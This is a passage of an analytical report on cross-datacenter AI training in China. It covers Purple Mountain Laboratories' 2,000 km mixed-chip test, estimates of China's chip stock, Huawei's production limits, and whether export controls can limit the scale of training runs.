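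Purple Mountain Laboratories develops software for these smaller customers, so it has an interest in this view. But official plans also point to small jobs. China Daily reports programmes to give small and medium-sized companies access to computing, including "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks". Chongqing's city government (2026) wants 100 exaflops of schedulable AI computing by 2027 and more than 10,000 companies that use computing. If those companies shared the capacity equally, each would have the equivalent of about ten H200s. The city also plans a cluster of at least 10,000 chips, which it calls a "token factory", a term for a center that mainly runs finished models.

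Companies that need more computing power are building larger sites. China Mobile is developing datacenter parks that will each draw about a gigawatt, enough for several hundred thousand advanced chips. Private computing companies have invested more than 200 billion yuan in Inner Mongolia, where electricity is cheap and the network delay to Beijing is at most 5 milliseconds. Concentrating new chips in such places avoids most of the problems of splitting a training run across datacenters, if the chips are available.

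If a large split run takes place on the network, a single carrier is the most likely organizer. China Telecom has six domestic clusters of the 10,000-chip class and owns the fiber between its centers, so it would not have to negotiate over waiting lists or payment. The reported 2 trillion yuan plan would strengthen this position by placing most of the new centers under two carriers.

Job scheduling can help large training runs indirectly. If a cluster of 10,000 chips spends a fifth of its time on small tasks, and a scheduler moves them to idle chips elsewhere, the cluster gains the equivalent of 2,000 chips for training. No model has to be split across sites, and the small tasks are well suited to older chips. But the gain ends when the cluster is full, and a run that needs more chips than any one site has must still be split.

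## A 2,000 km test with chips of two makers

Purple Mountain Laboratories has tried to split single training runs between centers that differ in location, owner and make of chip. 周 and colleagues published the results in August 2025, a month after Shanghai AI Laboratory announced its 1,500 km connection but gave hardly any details. They list the settings and the time per step for almost every run, so readers can check their percentages. But the test was very small, using 24 Nvidia accelerators, plus four Chinese cards in one run.

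### The testbed

The testbed has three clusters, each with its own management software, and a fourth that controls them. Cluster 1 is labeled Qingyang, in Gansu, and cluster 3 is labeled Hangzhou, about 1,300 km away in a straight line. A central router connects to two of the clusters over separate fibers of 2,000 km each, so data between any two clusters travels at least that far. Light takes 10 milliseconds to cover 2,000 km of fiber. 周 and colleagues do not say that the fiber runs between the two cities, and two links of the same round-number length may well be loops like China Telecom's. They also do not give the link's normal capacity.

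The Nvidia chips were H20s, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 export rule. An H20 performs at most 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than a sixth of an H200's speed, so all 24 together are slower than four H200s. The AI model was a version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral. 周 and colleagues extended it from 32 layers to 70, giving it 101 billion parameters, about 28 billion of them active. Nobody uses Mixtral in this form, so it probably served only as a workload for measuring speed.

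Some runs tested how the software handles clusters with different owners. When no cluster had three free servers with eight H20s each, the scheduler kept the job waiting until the user allowed it to combine centers with different owners. It proposed a combination, but another user took some of the chips first and the job could not start. Training began after the user agreed to let the scheduler displace lower-priority work. The software for shared waiting lists and priorities therefore works in a laboratory, but 周 and colleagues do not name the owners of the three clusters.

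### Hiding the transfers behind computation

In the main runs, four chips in one server shared each layer by tensor parallelism, and the layers formed a pipeline of six stages. There was only one copy of the model, so there were no gradients to combine between copies. The long link therefore carried only pipeline traffic. Each micro-batch contained two sequences of 16,384 tokens, and Mixtral passes on 4,096 two-byte numbers per token:

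2 × 16,384 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 268 megabytes

A step with 15 micro-batches sends 4 gigabytes in each direction. Data parallelism between the sites would have required sending 202 gigabytes, 50 times as much. A step takes about a minute, so the pipeline traffic averages only half a gigabit per second.

Even so little traffic slows training if the chips stop to wait for it. 周 and colleagues avoid most of the waiting by starting each transfer before the computation that can hide it. Once the pipeline is full, a stage repeats this cycle:

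1. It starts receiving the input for its next forward pass and sending the gradients from its last backward pass.
2. While these transfers run, it computes the forward pass for the current micro-batch.
3. It starts sending the result to the next stage and receiving the gradients it will need for a later backward pass.
4. While these transfers run, it computes the backward pass for an earlier micro-batch.

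Like GeoPipe, the system tested on Ascend chips over 120 km, the method gives the stages extra forward passes at the start of each step, which takes extra memory in both systems.

On the H20s, a stage needed about 3 seconds to compute the forward and backward passes for one micro-batch. A 10-gigabit link would deliver 268 megabytes in about a fifth of a second, plus 10 milliseconds for the signal to travel the distance, which leaves ample time to overlap the transfer with computation.

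A transfer can still slow computation on the same chip, because communication software normally occupies part of the GPU. 周 and colleagues therefore copy the data to the server's main memory and let a separate program on the CPU send it. HETHUB and H2 treat this route as the slower option, and Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, likewise added a direct route for higher performance. In a long-distance pipeline, however, the extra copying takes a few hundredths of a second and happens while the chips are computing.

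### Results with one kind of chip

All the runs in this table used the same 24 H20s or the same number of them at two sites:

| Run | Sequences per step | Seconds per step | Tokens per GPU per second | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 30 | 60.7 | 337 | baseline |
| Two sites | 30 | 68.4 | 299 | 88.75% |
| Two sites, competing traffic | 30 | 171.1 | 120 | 35% |
| Two sites, competing traffic, reserved capacity | 30 | 70.2 | 292 | 86% |
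| Two sites, link cut to 400 megabits per second | 30 | 185.3 | 111 | 33% |
| Two sites, transfers overlapped | 30 | 64.4 | 318 | 94.26% |
| One site, larger batch | 128 | 210.4 | 415 | baseline |
| Two sites, larger batch | 128 | 214.8 | 407 | 97.95% |

The single-site baseline was reasonably fast, so poor tuning there does not explain the high relative efficiencies. At 337 tokens per second, each H20 performed about 57 trillion operations per second, or 38 percent of its peak, and the larger batch raised this to 47 percent.

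Splitting the run initially added 7.7 seconds to each step, but little of that came from distance. Fifteen trips in each direction at 10 milliseconds each add up to only 0.3 seconds. Most of the rest must have come from the link's limited bandwidth and the software that moved the data. Overlapping the transfers cut the added time to 3.7 seconds per step.

Link capacity mattered far more. At 400 megabits per second, sending 4 gigabytes takes 80 seconds, which is longer than a whole step at one site, so overlapping the transfer with computation could not have hidden all of the delay in that run. 周 and colleagues included the run to test their scheduler, which offered the user a pair of clusters joined by the slow link when its network check was off. Turning the check on excluded that pair, and throughput returned to 299 tokens per GPU per second.

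Competing traffic did almost as much damage as the slow link, which suggests it left the training run with around half a gigabit per second. The remedy was what the laboratory calls a deterministic network, which reserves fixed channels in the optical equipment and schedules when packets leave so that other users' data cannot crowd them out. In a separate demonstration in December 2025, engineers sent 50 gigabits per second of competing traffic over two connections. The reserved connection kept its full 50 gigabits per second, while the ordinary one fell from 42 to less than 1, according to Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025). This protection may be the most useful result of the test for a carrier's customers, since few will have a 2,000 km fiber to themselves.

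The best figure, 97.95 percent, comes from putting more text into each step, which also helps at a single site. Six stages are idle for 25 percent (5 ÷ 20) of a step with 15 micro-batches, but for 7 percent of a step with 64. The larger batch should therefore increase speed by 24 percent, and the measured gain at one site was 23 percent.

The settings list overlap as off for the two larger-batch runs, which is hard to reconcile with their times. Without overlap, the split added 7.7 seconds over 15 micro-batches, so it should have added more over 64. It added only 4.4 seconds, close to the 3.7 seconds measured with overlap on. The 97.95 percent run therefore probably used overlap too.

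A batch of 128 sequences contains 2.1 million tokens, which is normal for pretraining but large for the laboratory's intended customers. A company adapting a model to 100 million tokens of its own text would get only 48 steps. For such a job, 94 percent is the more realistic figure.

The larger figure spread in the press. Liu Yunjie, who leads a national project called the Future Network Test Facility, told Science and Technology Daily that computing pooled over 2,000 km could reach 98 percent of a single datacenter's efficiency. The facility is a fiber network through 40 cities with its headquarters at Purple Mountain Laboratories, according to 环球网's *未来网络试验设施正式投入运行,完成120项重大创新试验* (2025), so the number probably comes from the white paper's test. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) repeated it as the efficiency of a system that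 unites the country's top computing centers. Neither article gives the number of chips used in the measurement. Liu also described training a model with on the order of 100 billion parameters in more than 500,000 steps of about 16 seconds each. That must refer to a different set-up, since the fastest step in the white paper took 54.5 seconds.

### Checking the mixed-chip figure

One run added four BI-150 cards from the Chinese chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX to the 24 H20s. With overlap on, it completed a step of 30 sequences in 54.5 seconds, a total of 9,019 tokens per second. 周 and colleagues divide this by 28 cards to get 322 tokens per second per card, which is 95.47 percent of the 337 for the H20s at one site. They report this percentage as the efficiency of mixed training.

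But each BI-150 card holds two chips, which the training software treated as separate accelerators. The settings specify four pipeline stages of eight chips each, for a total of 32. Dividing by 32 lowers the figure to 83.5 percent.

Counting chips is not quite fair either, because a BI-150 chip is weaker than H20. Ruijie's *算力卡推理评测*, a network equipment maker's test sheet for a card that it calls "XX150" but runs with the BI-150's driver, lists 96 trillion 16-bit operations per second for one chip and 192 trillion for the card. The H20's 148 trillion lies between the two. A third way is to count each card as 192 ÷ 148, or about 1.3 H20s:

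| Unit | Number of units | Tokens per unit per second | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 28 | 322 | 95.5% |
| Chip | 32 | 282 | 83.5% |
| H20 equivalent, by peak speed | 29.2 | 309 | 91.6% |

Peak speeds are only a rough guide, since chips differ in how much of their peak they reach. HETHUB and H2 dealt with this by measuring each kind of chip alone, but the white paper has no such measurement for the BI-150.

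A bigger problem is that the mixed run and its baseline divided the model differently. The baseline had six stages of four chips, while the mixed run had four stages of eight, which lowers the idle share from 25 percent to 3 ÷ 18, or 17 percent. That alone would raise throughput by 11 percent. The mixed run's total throughput was 11 percent higher than that of the 24 H20s alone, so the new arrangement could account for the entire gain.

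A run on the 24 H20s alone, in three stages of eight, would show whether the Iluvatar cards helped. By the same formula, a step would take about 52 seconds at one site and perhaps 55 across two, if sharing each layer among eight chips instead of four added no time. A step in the mixed run took 54.5 seconds. Wider sharing usually adds some time, so the Iluvatar cards may have helped a little, but the published results do not show that they did.

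The four cards could not have helped much in any case, because they have only 256 gigabytes of memory between them. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for at most 11 of the model's 70 layers, before counting intermediate results.

The run did show that the software works. It trained one model on chips from two makers across a 2,000 km link, with a scheduler choosing the sites, and the slower chips did not slow down the faster ones. But 周 and colleagues compare only speeds, so there is no evidence about whether mixing chips affected what the model learned.

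### From 24 chips to thousands

The split run peaked at about 9,800 tokens per second. At that rate, it would process about 2.5 billion tokens in three days, the laboratory's example of a typical job. That is plenty for adapting a model to a company's documents, but a trillion tokens would take more than three years.

Some of the method should carry over to larger runs. A developer with more chips can add more pipelines, each with its own copy of the model, and split each one between the sites at the same layer. All copies of each layer are then at the same site, so their gradients never cross the long link. For about a thousand H20s in 42 pipelines, traffic on that link would average 22 gigabits per second, well below the capacity of the 400-gigabit connections between China's computing hubs. 周 and colleagues started a run with two pipelines on 32 H20s, using a slightly smaller model, but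 don't report its speed.

The high percentages are much harder to carry over, because they depend on giving every pipeline many micro-batches. If each of the 42 pipelines received 64 micro-batches, a step would contain 88 million tokens, whereas China Telecom used 4 to 8 million in the early steps of TeleChat2's training. With 6 million tokens per step, each pipeline would get about four micro-batches, and its stages would be idle more than half the time even if all the chips were in one building. Smaller micro-batches would help. Interleaving layers, as in TeleChat2, would also help but would add traffic between sites.

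Faster chips would also lower relative efficiency. On H200s running at the same share of their peak speed, the larger-batch step would take 31 seconds instead of 210. If the split still added 4.4 seconds, relative efficiency would be about 88 percent rather than 98.

The test is also too small to show much about reliability. A run on 24 chips in three servers may go for weeks without a fault, whereas the 33-day run over nine clusters had 41 failures. In a pipeline that spans two sites, a failure at either site stops both.

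## Can chip restrictions cap the scale of training?

Twenty-four chips cannot train a large model in a useful time, however well engineers connect them. China as a whole has millions of chips, so the effect of export controls depends on how much of that stock a developer could bring into one run. For a run over several sites,

training compute = (sum over sites of chips × peak speed × utilization) × cross-site efficiency × time

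Utilization here refers to each site by itself, and cross-site efficiency is the share of their combined speed that the sites keep when they train one model together. Pooling adds more sites to the sum but loses some efficiency.

### What pooling can and cannot add

Suppose a company has one cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910B chips and nine of 5,000. At the 34 percent utilization that China Telecom reached with TeleChat2, each chip performs about 128 trillion operations per second. In 90 days, the largest cluster could do 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. All ten together could do 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cross-site efficiency of 95 percent.

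The exact cross-site efficiency matters less than the attention it gets would suggest. The largest of the ten clusters has 18 percent of the chips, so pooling all ten speeds up the run whenever cross-site efficiency is above 18 percent. At 60 percent, the pooled clusters would still be 3.3 times as fast as the largest one alone. A developer that badly needs one very large run can therefore accept a large loss of efficiency.

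However, pooling adds no chips. It raises the limit on a training run from the company's largest cluster to its total stock, and while the 55,000 chips train one model, they cannot serve customers or test new ideas. Epoch AI, which tracks the computing behind AI models, finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the company's one-time fivefold gain makes up for about one year of growth, after which it needs more chips to keep up.

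Training for longer has limits too. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and suggests that developers could spread training across more clusters if runs stop getting longer. That would apply equally to American and Chinese developers.

### China's stock of chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article from spring 2026, adds up China's chips from every supply channel. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, converts them to H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an Nvidia H100. An H200 counts as one, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77.

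| Source | H100 equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic equivalents, and nine other Chinese companies made the rest. A training run that used chips from all ten would have at most 29 percent more peak speed than one that used only Huawei's. Adding the foreign chips in China would help much more, because their total peak speed equals that of all the domestic chips.

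The figure for smuggling is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it at 660,000 through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, partly because it assumes more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors. That total would be roughly a third of China's AI computing, and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

Official Chinese figures fit the estimate fairly well. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If this counts 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100s, against Zakaria's count of 1.8 million inside China. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) puts the total at 2,592 exaflops by the end of September 2026, or about 2.6 million H100s on the same assumption.

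ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino, based on the workloads that China's chips run. His *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also arrives at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the total depends on an assumed utilization rate. The workloads he counts require only about 558,000 H100 equivalents, which he divides by 20 percent, the share of China's chips he assumes are in use at any moment. With 10 or 30 percent, both of which he considers plausible, the estimate would be 5.6 or 1.9 million.

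The United States has several times as much AI computing capacity as China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts American capacity at about seven times China's.

### Domestic production

China can close this gap only by acquiring or making more chips. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so their combined computing power will be less than 4 percent of that of Nvidia's chips.

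High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor in stacks and feeds it data, is the tightest limit on Huawei's output this year. Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
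| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the chips use Chinese HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, when a model reads its prompt, so many of those 750,000 chips will probably never be used for training. The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about a million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, or about 1 percent of Nvidia's output then. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would still be only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

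The supply of processors is less tight. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes them, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. In the firm's baseline forecast, Ascend chips require at most 20,000 of those. But SMIC's process fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as the one Nvidia uses for its newest chips, and Epoch AI expects this disadvantage to last through 2030. Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that turning a wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes about eight months, compared with three at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

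As Chinese memory production grows, weak processors will become the larger problem. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory over Huawei's domestic supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. It expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7-fold to ninefold over the same period. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, which is still less than Nvidia makes this year.

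Pooling cannot relax any of these limits, because they all reduce the total, but trade policy can. For example, the roughly 600,000 H200s that were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval equal about two thirds of Huawei's output for 2026.

### How large a run could the whole stock support?

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, it would take about 160,000 H100s three months. The next table applies the same assumptions to different parts of China's stock, with no loss from splitting the run:

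| Chips | H100 equivalents | Training compute in 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom's 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | 6,300 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 4% |
| Corvino's estimate of chips for training in China | 128,000 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 80% |
| All chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 5.6 times |
| All chips in China | 1.8 million | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 11 times |
| All chips, including those rented abroad | 2.8 million | 8.7 × 10²⁷ | 17 times |

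Few Chinese developers publish enough to estimate how much compute their largest runs took. Pretraining TeleChat2-115B took about a seventieth of Grok 4's training compute. If each of the 50,000 chips used to train Meituan's LongCat-2.0 matched an Ascend 910B and ran for three months at TeleChat2's utilization, the run would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's total. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 65 billion for each token. Even training it on 50 trillion tokens would have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

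In principle, the chips in China could support a training run far larger than any a Chinese developer is known to have attempted. But Corvino estimates that 431,000 of the H100 equivalents in use are needed to run models, leaving 128,000, or 23 percent, for training. Those are shared among five large companies, ten medium-sized laboratories, several state and military users, and developers of video models and self-driving cars. These users also devote much of their training capacity to experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use far more computing for experiments than for final training.

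If the government took over 23 percent of all the chips in China, about 410,000 H100 equivalents, and used them all for a single three-month training run, the run could reach 2.6 times Grok 4's training compute at 40 percent of peak speed. At 16 percent, which Di-PS reached over nine clusters, it would about match Grok 4's training compute. No one else in China could train a model during the run without taking chips away from inference.

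If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, today's largest would need about ten times as much computing as Grok 4 did. It would occupy 1.6 million H100s for three months, nearly as many as Zakaria counted in China. China's chips, if pooled, could thus have matched the largest American run of 2025 by taking a great deal of computing from other uses, but they probably could not match the largest of late 2026.

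### Larger single sites

Chinese companies are also trying to raise the limit in the ordinary way, with larger clusters:

| Site | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Meituan | 50,000 domestic accelerators | Has trained LongCat-2.0 |
| Huawei, Horinger in Inner Mongolia | Up to 286 megawatts for AI | Built |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | About 1 gigawatt, Chinese chips | Construction complete, partly operating in July 2026 |
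| Sugon 8000 | Room for over 100,000 domestic accelerators | Hardware shown in October 2026, scientific programs running |
| JD Cloud and Moore Threads | 100,000 domestic GPUs | Planned |

Z.ai's site would be the most important for training if it were full. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reports that Z.ai intends it for its most advanced models, but gives no number of chips. Huawei's site provides a basis for a rough guess at its computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's site has 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's datacenter in Tennessee and the world's largest. If Z.ai's site had the same computing power per megawatt as Huawei's, it would have about a quarter of Colossus 2's at a full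 gigawatt.

Sugon 8000 has already run programs, though nobody has reported training a large language model on it. Wang and Ma (2026) write in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* that more than 20 programs have run on the full system. Their examples are scientific, such as simulations of materials, weather and celestial bodies. They also say the machine can support over 100,000 accelerators, which doesn't establish how many it contains.

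JD Cloud and Moore Threads announced plans for a 100,000-GPU cluster in September, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). Card counts like this one can be misleading because chips differ in performance. By Zakaria's figures, Moore Threads had shipped about 25,000 chips by mid-2025, each equivalent to 0.15 H100s. At that rate, 100,000 chips would equal 15,000 H100s, although the company's newer chips are probably faster.

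Huawei pools chips inside a single site. Its next SuperPoD is due to connect 8,192 chips, each able to send a terabyte per second into the network. That is more than a thousand times each chip's share of the link in China Telecom's 500 km run. But Epoch AI explains that Huawei joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD, so data between distant chips crosses shared connections that may be congested. Cao (2026) reports in *Supernodes hold promise to break China’s AI bottlenecks* that Chen Daliang, who heads the Shanghai computing provider Suanova, rejected the idea that putting enough GPUs together makes such a system.

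Companies can also pool large sites, and a split run would work far better across two clusters of 50,000 chips than across a hundred of 1,000. But companies that can fill such a large site have less reason to split a run.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Those who think the controls have failed point mainly to the performance of Chinese models. Kimi K3 came so close to the best American models that Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded China could catch up quickly even if American laboratories pulled ahead again. According to Tom's Hardware, Bank of America analysts led by Alex Liu wrote that K3 shows Chinese developers can make large advances despite limited computing power. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Chi and Xu that developers can now train Chinese models on Chinese chips at scale.

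On the other side, an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that Washington should keep its controls. It cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that the Ascend 910C delivers 60 percent of the H100's performance. *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that developers with a tenth of their rivals' computing power probably cannot make up the difference through better methods.

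The two sides are partly talking about different things. K3 is evidence of model quality, and a developer can get a good model from a smaller run by using its computing well. Moonshot says K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing as the previous model's. Outside help may also have contributed. Axios notes that Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and that Chinese companies have smuggled in many restricted chips. None of this shows that Moonshot ran an especially large training run or pooled distant chips for it.

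*Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a method narrows the gap between developers only if it helps those with few chips more than those with many. A new algorithm that everyone can copy leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. Distillation does favor the followers, and Epoch AI estimates that it could cut the computing they need severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Pooling chips helps China catch up only to the extent that its chips are more scattered than America's, since American companies can split training runs too.

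The size of China's lag suggests that the controls limit the scale of training more than the quality of the models. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of up to nine months. If computing alone determined quality, a sevenfold gap in computing would mean a lag of about 14 months, assuming fivefold growth per year. Better methods, distillation and more efficient designs seem to make up for part of the shortage. This calculation is crude because there is no agreed way to measure the lead or the lag.

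Developers describe the shortage as a serious constraint. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 because of it, Chi and Xu report. He also said a redesign had made M4 55 times as efficient as two months earlier, so the shortage had pushed his team towards methods that save computing. The article does not separate the savings in training from those in running the model.

Moonshot and Z.ai both seem to depend on chips abroad. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The loss would matter less if domestic chips spread across many sites were a good substitute. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, was due in November,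 but the new American rule on overseas datacenters could delay it until 2027. Z.ai already has a partly operating gigawatt site and several clusters of more than 10,000 chips, but these are apparently not enough.

Both accounts come from unnamed sources, and Chinese developers may have reasons to exaggerate or hide their difficulties. Chips are only part of Z.ai's problem. One of the sources said that American companies' safeguards against distillation had already delayed GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* attributes the developers' difficulties to both the government's rules and their American rivals.

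Evidence from Moonshot and Z.ai suggests that Chinese developers can use their overseas chips for large training runs. Zakaria doubted this because of the delay over long distances, but the objection is technically weak. A developer in Beijing can run a whole training job inside one datacenter in Malaysia, so the distance affects only the commands it sends and the results it receives. Overseas chips make up more than a third of Zakaria's total, so the November rule could remove more of China's usable stock than any plausible improvement in pooling would recover. The Business Times reports that Asian datacenters are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand.

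### Would anyone notice a run spread over small clusters?

Pooling might weaken the controls in another way, by letting a developer stay below the size at which a rule applies. The November rule sets that size at about 760 H200s per datacenter. At 40 percent of peak speed, the number of sites just under that threshold that a run would need is:

| Run | Training compute | Sites and time |
|---|---|---|
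| Di-PS, 33-day run | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 site for 53 days |
| TeleChat2-115B, pretraining | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 sites for 88 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 211 sites for 90 days |

The threshold would not prevent a run the size of the Di-PS one, even at a single site. A run like Grok 4's would need hundreds of sites, whereas Li and colleagues used nine clusters in production and 16 in their tests. Spreading training across sites to avoid the rule is most realistic for runs between these two sizes. Ten sites could do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, more than three times the compute used to pretrain TeleChat2-115B.

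Network traffic might not reveal a training run spread across datacenters. Combining gradients at every step requires special equipment and leaves a large bill, but two-stage optimization transfers data only occasionally, and those transfers could look like a company backing up its files.

The rule already covers a single operator's "linked data centers". It is harder to apply to a developer that rents from ten unrelated companies and connects the sites itself. None of the companies needs to know about the others, and an exporter needs a licence only if it knows where its chips' computing power will go.

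Counting chips by customer would deal with this better than counting them by site. Zakaria argues for a "know your customer" system, in which cloud companies identify who rents their chips, so that officials can add up a developer's total wherever the chips are. A developer could still split its total among front companies, which are already common in smuggling. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a pass-through company, which redirected servers to China.

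Officials can also count the chips. According to press reports cited in *Diversion and resale*, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 drew attention without anyone needing to know what those chips were computing. The Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it, would make this kind of check routine.

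The export controls apply to sales of chips, memory and manufacturing equipment, so planning to spread chips over many sites does not help a company get around them. They do not depend on inspecting clusters inside China, which American officials cannot do at any size. Pooling chips across sites may still make smuggling more worthwhile. One vendor told reporters that customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, too few for a large training run. In two-stage training, each batch could serve as a small cluster if it had enough memory for the whole model.

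Any future agreement that limited the size of training runs themselves would face greater difficulty. Cottier and Bye could study Huawei's Horinger site from satellite images because it covers several zones where villages used to stand. A thousand chips in an ordinary datacenter do not stand out in such images, so inspectors would need records of who owns the chips and what they are used for.
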